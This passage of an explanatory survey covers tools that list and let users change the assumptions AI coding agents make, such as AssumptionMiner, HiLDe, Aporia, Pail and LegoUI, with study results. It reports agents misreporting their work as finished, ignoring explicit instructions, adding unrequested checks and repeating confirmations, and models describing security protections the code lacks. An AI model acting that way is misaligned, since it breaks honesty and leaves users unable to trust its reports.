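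3. In the formatting phase, it turns each decision into a record with fixed fields.
4. A separate step links each record to the lines of code it concerns.

Each record contains one of Wu's six categories, a plain-language description, a reason for the choice, the alternatives, a confidence between 0 and 1, and a severity (low, medium or high). It is shown as a red, amber or green card, and pointing at the card highlights the code. For the login example, one description reads "Passwords are hashed with MD5, a cryptographically broken algorithm", and the first alternative is bcrypt.

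The explanation in the reason field may not be why the code came out that way. The model that fills in the field has only the prompt and the code, so it supplies a plausible explanation. For example, the models that explained a sparse Japanese shop page by Japanese taste gave a plausible reason, but it may not be why the page was sparse.

Wu got the best results among open models by combining two of them in an ensemble. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B found slightly more of the assumptions, while a slightly larger share of DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite's records were correct. The ensemble pools both models' records for a program and averages their confidence within each category. If the average is at least 0.5, it keeps only the most confident record in that category.

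The ensemble can therefore report only one assumption of each kind. In the two-numbers function, Wu classes two assumptions as error policy. One is that only one valid pair exists, and the other is that the function should return an empty list when it finds no pair. The ensemble could report only one of these.

### Two scores for the same list

Wu scored the lists against reference lists for 180 short Python programs. Let $P$ be the share of a tool's entries that match a reference entry, and $R$ the share of reference entries that the tool found. The usual combined score is

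$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

Under the looser of two matching rules, an entry counts as correct if the reference list for that program has an entry in the same category that hasn't already been matched. The ensemble scored 0.816 by this rule. A tool that reported "only one pair exists" would get full credit even if the reference entry was about the empty list.

The stricter rule also requires the two descriptions to concern the same decision, which a program judges by how similar the sentences are in meaning. Under this rule, the ensemble's score fell to 0.66, which means about 450 of its 689 entries matched and it missed about 225 of the 676 reference assumptions.

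The stricter score is a better guide than the 0.816, which is even less informative than this drop suggests. Four of the six categories each occur in at least three quarters of the programs. Wu's published frequencies imply that if a tool printed one entry in each of those four categories for every program, without reading any code, about 572 of its 720 entries would match and it would score about 0.82. Wu compares the ensemble with a tool that reads only the comments in the code, which scored 0.225. A blind list of common categories would have been a much tougher comparison.

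Even 0.66 is a rough figure. Wu set the similarity threshold using 30 hand-labelled pairs of descriptions, and it reproduced 24 of the labels. GPT-4o drafted the reference lists and people checked only a few of them, so an entry without a match may be a real assumption that GPT-4o left out. GPT-4o scored 0.81 by the stricter rule, but against lists it had drafted itself. All the models are now old, and a current one might do considerably better.

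The security results are the most worrying, although they come from only five reference assumptions. Even with the looser rule, only three of Qwen's seven security entries and four of DeepSeek's ten matched. Some of the false entries described protections the code did not have, such as the one-hour expiry mentioned earlier. The models also missed assumptions that are hard to see in the code. The line `users = {}` creates an empty table in memory, with no indication that a restart will erase every account.

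In preliminary tests on the 30 new tasks, the two-phase prompt scored 0.59, while a prompt asking for clarifying questions scored 0.37 against the same reference lists. The comparison is somewhat unfair because clarifying questions aren't meant to describe code, but it suggests that sensible questions about a request only partly overlap with the choices in the resulting program.

Wu did not test the tool with developers, and leaves open whether it would improve their decisions.

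### Calculating the list instead of writing it

A model that reads code can report things the code doesn't do. Councilman, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Formal Verification of LLM-Generated Code from Natural Language Prompts*, describe a way around this for Ansible, a small language for setting up computers. Ansible scripts install software, create files and add users. The researchers' system, Astrogator, calculates how a script goes beyond the request:

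1. The request is put into a restricted language that resembles English, with statements such as "install zsh". The user confirms that the statement is right.
2. Astrogator translates both the statement and the generated script into a notation in which each step reads something about the computer or changes something on it.
3. It works through both without fixing what is on the computer beforehand. If a step depends on whether a file exists, it follows both possibilities. Each path produces a pair, consisting of what had to be true at the start and what changed.
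4. It compares the pairs. The script must make every change in the statement and must not contradict its conditions. Any other starting condition the script relies on is an assumption, and any other change is an additional action. Astrogator can report both to the user.

Let $U$ be the set of programs the user would accept and $[\![s]\!]$ the set that satisfies the statement $s$. If $s$ is fair, $U$ lies inside $[\![s]\!]$. A script $p$ that passes the comparison is in $[\![s]\!]$ but may not be in $U$. The researchers write $p \setminus s$ for the leftover conditions and changes, which only the user can judge.

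For example, when asked to download a project with git, some models wrote scripts that used git directly, which assumes it is already on the computer, while others wrote scripts that installed it first, which requires administrator rights. Either choice could be unwelcome, and a user who had never thought about git would learn of it from the report.

The restricted language can expose a misreading before anyone checks a script. The researchers asked six models to "copy a file from /path/a to /path/b", meaning that both paths were on the remote computer. All six wrote code that copied the file from the controlling computer instead. Statements in the restricted language can specify which computer each path is on, so the user has a chance to notice the misreading.

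Astrogator derives the leftovers from the script's behaviour, so if its descriptions of the Ansible commands are correct, it would not invent an expiry time as Wu's extractor did. But people have to write those descriptions by hand, and any detail they leave out will also be missing from the report. Councilman and colleagues doubt that the method would work for every language. Code for a bakery website isn't limited to a short list of commands like Ansible's.

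The reporting step is also untested. The researchers evaluated the system on 21 tasks and accepted any script that satisfied the statement, whatever else it assumed or did. The system verified 83% of the correct scripts and identified 92% of the incorrect ones, but these figures don't measure whether users would understand the extra assumptions and actions or object to them.

### Safer code with the alternatives in view

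The best evidence that showing users choices changes what they accept comes from a security study. *HILDE* (Anaya González, Rothkopf and colleagues, 2025) presents a code-completion assistant that marks important decisions inside the code. At each step, HiLDe keeps some of the tokens the model would normally discard, and the model completes the line from each one. A second, smaller model explains how each alternative would change the result and scores how much the difference matters.

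That score is needed because a model's uncertainty is a poor guide to what the user should see. A model may be uncertain about a variable's name, which hardly matters, and very confident in a function that is popular but unsafe. HiLDe therefore adjusts the uncertainty for importance and highlights only a few places. Clicking one opens a list of alternatives with short explanations, and choosing an alternative makes the model rewrite the code that follows.

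Eighteen people, mostly students, tried it on four short tasks, two in Python and two in C:

- hash a password, generate a pair of cryptographic keys and store the login details in a database
- open a file only if it is inside a permitted folder
- write random numbers to a file
- read a name typed by the user and store it in memory

Each person did two tasks with HiLDe and two with an ordinary assistant that ran the same model and could show up to five complete alternatives. They were told to submit code they would be comfortable publishing, but were not told to concentrate on security.

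Participants' code had an average of 2.67 vulnerabilities with HiLDe and 3.89 with the ordinary assistant, a 31% reduction. Participants made 42 deliberate security repairs, 71% of them with HiLDe. Every password solution written with the ordinary assistant used insecure hashing. That assistant suggested only a fast hash without a salt (random data added to each password), while HiLDe's alternatives included slower, safer methods.

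Seeing the options seems to have given some participants a preference they didn't have before. One said HiLDe "helped me better realize my intent instead of express my intent". With the ordinary assistant, five participants took a pattern's recurrence across the complete alternatives as a sign that it was correct or standard. That inference is risky because models often repeat the same mistake.

The alternatives can also limit what people consider. In the folder task, many participants picked an option that blocked one way of escaping the permitted folder, but none of those using HiLDe chose the function that would also have stopped an attack through symbolic links (files that point to other files). Only one person fixed the whole problem, using the ordinary assistant after reading the documentation.

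Participants took about twice as long to accept a suggestion with HiLDe, and three found the highlighting or the number of options overwhelming at times. Anaya González and colleagues chose tasks likely to produce vulnerabilities and tuned the system towards security, where some options are clearly better than others. The result may not apply to choices of layout or content, where a second model can't easily score what matters to a particular owner.

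### Knowing what one's own program does

*Decision-Oriented Programming with Aporia* measured whether programmers could describe their own software correctly afterwards, which is closer to measuring whether they notice assumptions than HiLDe's study, which measured the code. Aporia shows programmers five yes/no questions at a time, with arguments for each answer and links to relevant code. It stores the answers in an editable list called the Decision Bank, writes tests for each answer, and builds the feature when the programmer is satisfied.

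The 14 programmers had 25 minutes for each of two tasks on a website for managing conference papers. One was the access-control task mentioned earlier, and the other was to show administrators a ranked list of eligible reviewers. They used Aporia for one task and Claude Code for the other, both running Claude Sonnet 4.6. Afterwards, without access to the code, they wrote down the rules they thought their software followed, and the researchers compared each rule with what the code did.

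| Measure | Aporia | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Rules described, on average | 10.93 | 10.43 |
| Described rules that contradicted the code | 4.7% | 12.1% |
| Rules in the code that went unmentioned, on average | 1.71 | 2.57 |

The difference in contradictions was statistically significant, but the difference in unmentioned rules was not (p = 0.124). Unmentioned rules are the closest measure here of assumptions that nobody noticed. For example, one participant's code sorted the reviewers alphabetically, but the participant's description didn't mention the order. The count is only a rough measure, because participants may have been aware of a rule and forgotten to mention it.

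This pattern makes sense because the Decision Bank records only what the programmer decided, so it omits any choice that no question raised. Participants made about three times as many decisions with Aporia as with Claude Code, which left far fewer choices to the agent, but still some. A report of those choices in the finished code, like the one AssumptionMiner attempts, would complement the questions.

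### Whether people read what they see

Pail, a programming tool presented in *Beyond Code Generation* (Zamfirescu-Pereira, Jun and colleagues, 2025), keeps a separate list of choices the model made without asking. The researchers designed it after watching five students build small programs with ChatGPT and Claude over six weeks. The students discussed a hidden decision only when they happened to notice a visible effect. When the chatbots mentioned assumptions, these usually appeared in paragraphs of explanation that the students almost never read closely.

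Pail shows the model's implicit choices in a panel beside the chat, under the heading "Implicit Decisions". Each entry comes with a reason, two or three alternatives and a button to try them. Once the user tries an alternative, it moves to a list of confirmed requirements. In the paper's example, a parent making a reading game sees that the model has chosen drag-and-drop and switches to tapping because the child finds dragging difficult.

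Eleven people, most of them experienced programmers, used Pail to make projects such as a children's learning game or an interactive feature for a news article. Each found at least one alternative they hadn't considered that influenced their design, and ten said the panel was useful. Nobody singled out the list of implicit decisions for praise, but several people drew ideas from the panel's less popular lists, including this one. The study had no comparison group, and because the researchers encouraged participants to use the panel, it can't show how many would have opened it on their own.

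Nearly everyone complained of too much information. One participant said of the tool's many questions, "I'm not gonna read it every time". Participants could read the panel comfortably when they stopped to do so, but had trouble keeping up after each request, when the code, the chat and the panel all changed at once. They tended to look for alternatives when they were stuck, and three who had a clear picture of what they wanted rarely looked for them. Participants also made little use of the reasons and trade-offs Pail supplied. Trying an alternative was easier than judging the reason for it, and Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues report that participants saw little cause to trust the reasons.

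Aporia's participants were similarly selective. They rated the Decision Bank 4.4 out of 5 for usefulness and often returned to it. They gave the tests 3.3, and 11 of the 14 said they didn't always engage with them. The researchers think participants preferred the Decision Bank because they could skim it. It put each decision in a separate short entry, while the tests were long and technical even with summaries.

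A tool can also show where the agent changed something without showing what it assumed. *Vibe-GUIDE* (Chou, Lee and colleagues, September 2026) tested an interface that draws the project as a graph of up to about eight parts, each named for what it does, and highlights the parts the agent has just changed. Sixteen developers extended a text-formatting program in three successive tasks. Eight used the graph and eight had only the chat, and all sixteen completed every task.

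Developers took a test about the features they had just built, and the median score was 6.0 out of 16 with the graph and 5.5 without it. Graph users earned more of their points from questions about how the parts fit together and fewer from questions about where the code was. These differences are tentative because each group had eight people and an AI marked the answers. The low scores in both groups are arguably more striking, since these trained developers were describing software they had made within the past hour.

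The graph didn't reliably lead people to examine what had changed. After 19 updates that named the affected parts, participants looked into one of those parts in only nine cases before making their next request. All eight graph users said they had accepted at least some changes without really checking them. That was reasonable in the experiment, because the supplied tests were passing and the software wasn't their own. But vibe coders in ordinary work are tempted to do the same when the page loads and the buttons respond. Highlighting also wouldn't have shown the assumption itself. If the bakery's "Orders" box lights up, the owner learns that something about orders has changed, but not that orders now stay in the customer's browser.

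### Guessing the assumption oneself

If people skim past a list of assumptions, a tool could make them work out an assumption for themselves. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tried this in an experiment on AI-assisted writing rather than coding. The 214 participants reviewed AI-generated plans and drafts for tasks such as analysing product reviews and tidying up meeting minutes. The researchers had planted an error in three of the five plans: a wrong step in one, a missing necessary step in another, and irrelevant steps in the third. Each draft followed its plan, including any errors.

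Participants first judged whether the plan and draft were ready to use. Then they went through one of four conditions before judging again:

- **Assumptions.** They picked a step in the plan and said what the AI must have assumed in choosing it, either from multiple-choice options or in their own words.
- **What-if.** They picked the most critical step and said how the result would change if it failed or were different.
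- **Both.** They answered the assumption question and then the what-if questions.
- **Neither.** They clicked a button to proceed.

The quizzes had no right or wrong answers. The assumption quiz reduced overreliance on the AI the most, and it didn't increase mental workload. Combining both quizzes gave no clear advantage and may have been counterproductive. Participants nevertheless rated the what-if questions more helpful. This is a reason for caution about the evidence on tools like Pail, much of which is what users said they found useful.

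It is uncertain how far the result applies to software. The participants looked for mistakes in a plan of four to six steps that they could read in full. The bakery's owner would be looking for unwanted choices, most of which aren't mistakes, in a program they can't read. The quiz also requires people to infer an assumption, whereas a list states it. Ghosh and colleagues did not test a plain list, so the benefit may come from the effort of answering, and reading a list might not have the same effect.

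### Too many entries, and false ones

A complete list of assumptions would be far too long for most users. At the rate Wu found in short functions, a 1,000-line website would have about 350, although that rate may not hold for websites. A tool has to choose which assumptions to show first, and existing tools mostly let a model judge which are important.

Models are probably better at judging the severity of choices that don't depend on local knowledge. MD5 is a poor way to store passwords in any shop, so a model can mark it red without knowing anything about the owner. But it has no reason to mark "customers can collect on any day" as severe unless it knows that this bakery is shut on Mondays. Wu's scores don't measure whether the severity labels were right. For choices that depend on local knowledge, showing more entries may be safer, grouped under headings such as ordering, payment and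 collection so the owner can skim them.

The wording of an assumption also matters. "Orders persist in localStorage" is accurate, but most bakers wouldn't understand it. "Orders stay in the customer's browser and are not sent to you" describes the same choice by its consequence, and hardly any owner would accept it.

Wu argues that missing an assumption is usually worse than listing a false one, because a developer can quickly reject an entry that doesn't fit the code. This is plausible for developers who check, but much less so for an owner who reads "Only you can see the orders" and can't inspect the database. If that entry is false, the owner is worse off than with no list, because without it they might have asked someone who can see the orders.

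To reduce false entries, Wu suggests requiring the model to find evidence in the code before it lists a security assumption. That would probably have prevented the invented expiry time. But many important security assumptions are about something missing from the code, such as a limit on password guesses, so no line can serve as evidence for them. A strict rule could remove these true entries along with the false ones.

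Running the program would be a better check in such cases. A tool could place an order in one browser, try to read it from another without logging in, and show the owner the result next to the entry. Aporia does something similar, but it writes tests only for decisions the programmer has settled. The tests also need checking, since Aporia sometimes found flaws in its own tests and left them unchanged to avoid changing the programmer's decisions.

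## Changing an assumption after the code exists

Suppose the bakery's owner learns that orders stay in the customer's browser and wants the site to email them instead. To contest an assumption is to reject or replace it and have the software change accordingly. That requires:

- a statement of the assumption, so that the owner knows what to object to
- an alternative, such as emailing each order to the bakery
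- a link from the assumption to the code that depends on it, here the order form and the page where the owner views orders
- a change to that code that leaves the rest of the site intact

A good list of assumptions supplies the statement and the alternative. Finding the right code and changing nothing else is harder.

### From MD5 to bcrypt

AssumptionMiner, the tool by Wu, attempts all of this. A developer rewrites an assumption or picks one of the listed alternatives, and the code stays as it is until they press a button to regenerate it. In the login example, replacing MD5 with bcrypt works like this:

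1. The tool looks up the code linked to the assumption, which is the body of the function that hashes passwords.
2. It gives a model that code, up to five lines on either side, and the old and new assumptions.
3. The model rewrites the hashing call and the way the code handles the salt.
4. The tool puts the new lines in place of the old ones and leaves the code for sessions and storage alone.

To link an assumption to code, the tool breaks the program into units such as functions, assignments and loops. It searches the kinds of unit typical of the assumption's category for words from the assumption's description or alternatives, then selects the smallest piece of code that contains them. The tool can choose the wrong code when those words also appear elsewhere. In one of Wu's examples, it edited a function called parse instead of one called encode.

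Wu tested the links on 109 assumptions for which two developers had checked the correct lines. A link counted as correct if

$$\frac{\text{lines in both regions}}{\text{lines in either region}} \ge 0.5$$

If the correct region is a single line, a two-line answer that includes it barely passes, and a three-line answer fails. The default method was right for 56.9% of the assumptions, and simple word matching for 60.6%. Having a model find the lines was right for 64.2% with Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, but only 56.0% with GPT-4o. These results differ by a handful of assumptions. Even the best method failed on more than a third of the assumptions, in programs about ten lines long.

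### Smaller edits and broken programs

Wu then had GPT-4o revise each of the 180 benchmark programs by replacing its most severe assumption with the first alternative listed for it. The edit distance is the number of single-character changes needed to turn the old program into the new one, divided by the length of the longer program.

| Method | Edit distance | Valid syntax |
|---|---|---|
| Rewrite only the linked code (AssumptionMiner) | 0.244 | 83.3% |
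| Give a model the whole program and ask for the change | 0.306 | 100% |
| Regenerate the program with the revised assumption | 0.549 | 100% |
| Rewrite the prompt by hand and generate again | 0.574 | 100% |

AssumptionMiner changed the least code, but 30 of its 180 programs were not valid Python. Asking a model to edit the whole program changed only slightly more code and never produced invalid syntax, so it looks like the better choice for most users. AssumptionMiner's remaining advantage is that it records which assumption led to which edit.

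A small edit distance also doesn't by itself show success, because a tool that ignored the request would have an edit distance of 0 and perfect syntax. Wu ran no functional tests, so the results don't show how many of the revised programs followed the new assumption.

Wu attributes most of the invalid programs to cascading edits, in which revising one assumption breaks code that depends on another. In the login example, a second assumption, that a wrong password returns False, depends on the MD5 hashing code. Replacing MD5 with bcrypt changes that code and makes the function inconsistent. Wu suggests rechecking every link after each revision and flagging those that no longer hold, but has not tested this.

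A cascading edit can also break a program without causing a syntax error. With MD5, a program can check a password by hashing what the visitor typed and comparing the result with the stored hash. Bcrypt normally adds a new random salt each time, so hashing the same password twice gives two different results. If the tool updates the hashing function but not the comparison, the program runs but rejects every correct password. Even a correct bcrypt comparison can't check passwords already stored as MD5 hashes, so a live site would have to support both methods for a while or ask its customers to choose new passwords.

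### Telling the agent to change it

Most users have no such tool and send the agent another message instead. For *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5.4 to read the logs of 20,574 real sessions. They found 16,118 episodes in which a developer corrected the agent or objected to what it had done.

In 38.33% of these episodes, the agent had broken an explicit instruction. Some agents kept asking for confirmation after developers had repeatedly told them to stop. Others followed a default instead of a stated preference, for example by adding checks for edge cases to a script that the developer wanted to keep minimal. Visible conflicts became less common between September 2024 and April 2026, but broken instructions made up a growing share of them.

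Only 9.33% of the episodes ended with a visible resolution, and in 91.49% of those the user had to correct the agent explicitly. Some of the other episodes may also have been resolved, because developers may have fixed the code by hand or moved on without comment. The study also starts from complaints, so it can't be used to measure how often a first correction works. *SWE-chat* (2026), which supplied some of the sessions, suggests that most sessions go reasonably well. A model gave 87.5% of them a success rating of at least 50, while the worst got between 2 and 15.

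Agents also misreported their own work in 22.58% of the episodes, for instance by saying it was finished before it was. An owner who asks for orders to arrive by email should therefore place a trial order and check the inbox.

A correction can also be as vague as the original request. An owner who rejects the cream background may mean just one page or every page the agent builds from now on. *TellOnce* (2026), which aims to make a single correction carry over to an agent's later actions, compared a simulated user with five real researchers. The simulation recognised 95.3% of the occasions that called for a correction, but its feedback captured the researcher's underlying preference only 66.8% of the time. It seems easier to tell that someone would object than to work out the general rule behind the objection.

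### Losing what already worked

Even when an agent makes the correction a user asks for, it can break something else. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Regression Accumulation in Multi-Turn LLM Programming Conversations*, gave six mostly older models 542 short Python tasks, each followed by the same seven requests for changes, such as adding input checks or caching. They reran the original tests after every change. In 40% to 73% of the tasks, depending on the model, something that had worked correctly stopped working.

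The main cause was new code that conflicted with earlier requirements. Requests to check inputs or accept more kinds of input were among the most damaging. New assumptions may explain part of this. A model that adds input checks has to decide what counts as invalid, and a strict choice could reject inputs used in the original tests.

Repeating a requirement doesn't always make a model follow it. In an example from *Benchmarking Correctness and Security in Multi-Turn Code Generation* (2025), the small model Qwen-3 8B had to write code that signs messages and rejects insecure algorithms. It succeeded when it received the whole task in one prompt. When it had to edit the code over several turns, it failed to carry the rule forward, even though the last request restated it. But starting again with one complete prompt is not reliably better. *FronTalk* (2026) tested 20 models on building web pages,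 and some did better step by step while others did better with everything in a single prompt.

Ma and colleagues had more success by having the system rerun the earlier tests after each change. If any failed, the system went back to the last working version and tried again. This raised final quality from 75.8% to 87.9% for DeepSeek-V3 and from 31.6% to 47.3% for Llama-3.1-8B. But this method protects only behavior that the tests cover. If the owner likes how the menu works but has never mentioned it, there may be no test to catch a change that breaks it.

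### Editing a description of the page

Another approach lets users edit a structured description from which the model builds the interface. *Bridging Gulfs in UI Generation through Semantic Guidance* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2026) divides this description into four levels: the product, its overall design, the features of a screen, and individual components. Users fill in as much as they like. After the model builds the page, a second model reads the code and a screenshot and fills in the entries the user left blank. If the user then changes an entry, the system sends the first model the changed value and the existing code to work from.

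Fourteen designers, engineers and product managers tried this system and a chat interface that used the same model to build pages. They rated how easy it was to make modifications at 6.00 out of 7 with the description and 3.71 with chat. Five said that changes they requested in chat also affected other parts of the page. One had asked for a change to the top of a page and found that buttons at the bottom had changed colour too.

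These ratings show that people felt more in control, but the researchers didn't measure how much of each page stayed the same. Their system regenerates the whole component every time and tries to preserve the rest only by instructing the model to do so. They acknowledge that the system still sometimes changes other parts.

LegoUI (Zhou, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) lets users reject an assumption before the page exists. It builds a description of the page in five stages, from requirements to style, and labels each item as coming from the prompt, the model or the user. Users can accept or reject items and add their own, and later stages take those decisions into account. They can also revise the description after seeing the page. One participant noticed that all the "Continue reading" links led to the same placeholder and corrected the description so that each led to its own page.

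Fifteen people, most of them beginners at using design generators, compared LegoUI with Claude Chat and Bolt. In the editing task, they gave LegoUI the best ratings overall, including for control and for adjusting unwanted decisions. Two preferred Bolt, and several found that LegoUI sometimes showed too much information.

Participants could easily judge whether a page needed a button or a search bar. They had more trouble with items about interactions or relations between pages, because the text didn't show what would happen. A baker could probably reject "a grid of picture cards" confidently, but might need to see an order go through before rejecting a rule about how the order form and the stock list interact. LegoUI also doesn't detect when a late edit contradicts an earlier one, so a description can end up with the same kind of conflict as code.

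### Keeping both versions

Users who can't decide from a description can compare working versions. *Choose Your Own Adventure* (Exarhakos, Cheng and Guo, 2026) presents EvoGraph, a code editor add-on that saves the code and the chat at each step in a branching graph. A user can return to any point, try something else from there, and compare or merge the results.

Twenty people with web-development experience spent 25 minutes improving one small application with EvoGraph and another with an ordinary chat assistant. They rated EvoGraph as less mentally demanding and easier to use for exploring alternatives. One participant used it to make three versions of a weather chart, compared them in the browser and continued from the favourite. Another, using the ordinary assistant, went back too far and lost working code. The researchers didn't assess the quality of the code.

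Comparing versions suits choices people can judge by looking, such as a cream or green background. But EvoGraph doesn't list the assumptions in each version, so the green version might also store orders differently without the owner noticing. To merge two versions, a model combines their code, which could introduce new conflicts. Returning to an earlier version restores the code and the chat, but it doesn't undo what the live site has done since, such as charging or emailing customers.

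### Contesting the frame

Changing the order form from delivery to collection leaves in place the larger assumption that the bakery should take orders through its own website at all. This assumption is part of the frame, the understanding of the request that determines which details come up. Tools that list alternatives for each detail may not offer any alternative to the frame.

Shaw, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Unsettling the Hegemony of Intention*, built an image-generation interface for questioning how a subject is framed. They call it Agonistic, after a political theory that treats open disagreement as necessary to democracy. When a user enters a subject, the interface finds related Wikipedia pages and ranks them by how contested they seem, using the average number of edits per editor. A model then uses the most contested pages to write interpretations that challenge the usual picture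 of the subject. Each comes with a source and a justification in the form "you may assume..., but...". The user chooses one, and can edit it, before seeing full results.

In the study, 29 students at one American university made a collage of ten images about a subject such as a historical event or a social group. They started with a plain image generator and then tried to improve the collage with three other interfaces in varying order. The table shows how many of the added images they had already intended to make.

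| Interface | Images already intended |
|---|---|
| Plain generator | 98% |
| Rewrites prompts to add demographic diversity | 95% |
| Suggests more detailed prompts | 90% |
| Agonistic | 67% |

Participants also found an error in their original idea, or changed it significantly, only when they used Agonistic, and they did so for 4% of the images. One student asked for the signing of the Declaration of Independence, saw an interpretation based on Haiti's declaration, and realised they had assumed the American one.

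Participants felt more in control with Agonistic than with the plain generator, and less in control when the interface rewrote their prompts. They could also still disagree. One participant rejected an image of a Sudanese Arab because it felt unfamiliar, despite wanting to represent that identity.

The researchers had instructed the model to challenge common assumptions and steered participants towards politically or socially significant subjects, so some rethinking was likely. Participants may also have tried to give the answers they thought the researchers wanted, and their new intentions were not necessarily better than their original ones.

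The finding about control is the most likely to apply to software. If a model silently replaces a user's plan, even with a sensible one, the user could feel that it is interfering. It could instead tell the bakery's owner, "You may assume that you need an online shop, but a phone number and a list of today's bread might be enough."

Good challenges would be harder to find for software, because Wikipedia's editors don't debate how a particular bakery should take orders. Customers and staff would be better sources. A regular without a smartphone might question the need for an online form, and the person who packs the bread might prefer a printed list. Timing also matters more for software, because a shop that is already taking orders is much harder to replace than an image. It would take less work to raise the question before the model writes the code, as Agonistic does with images.
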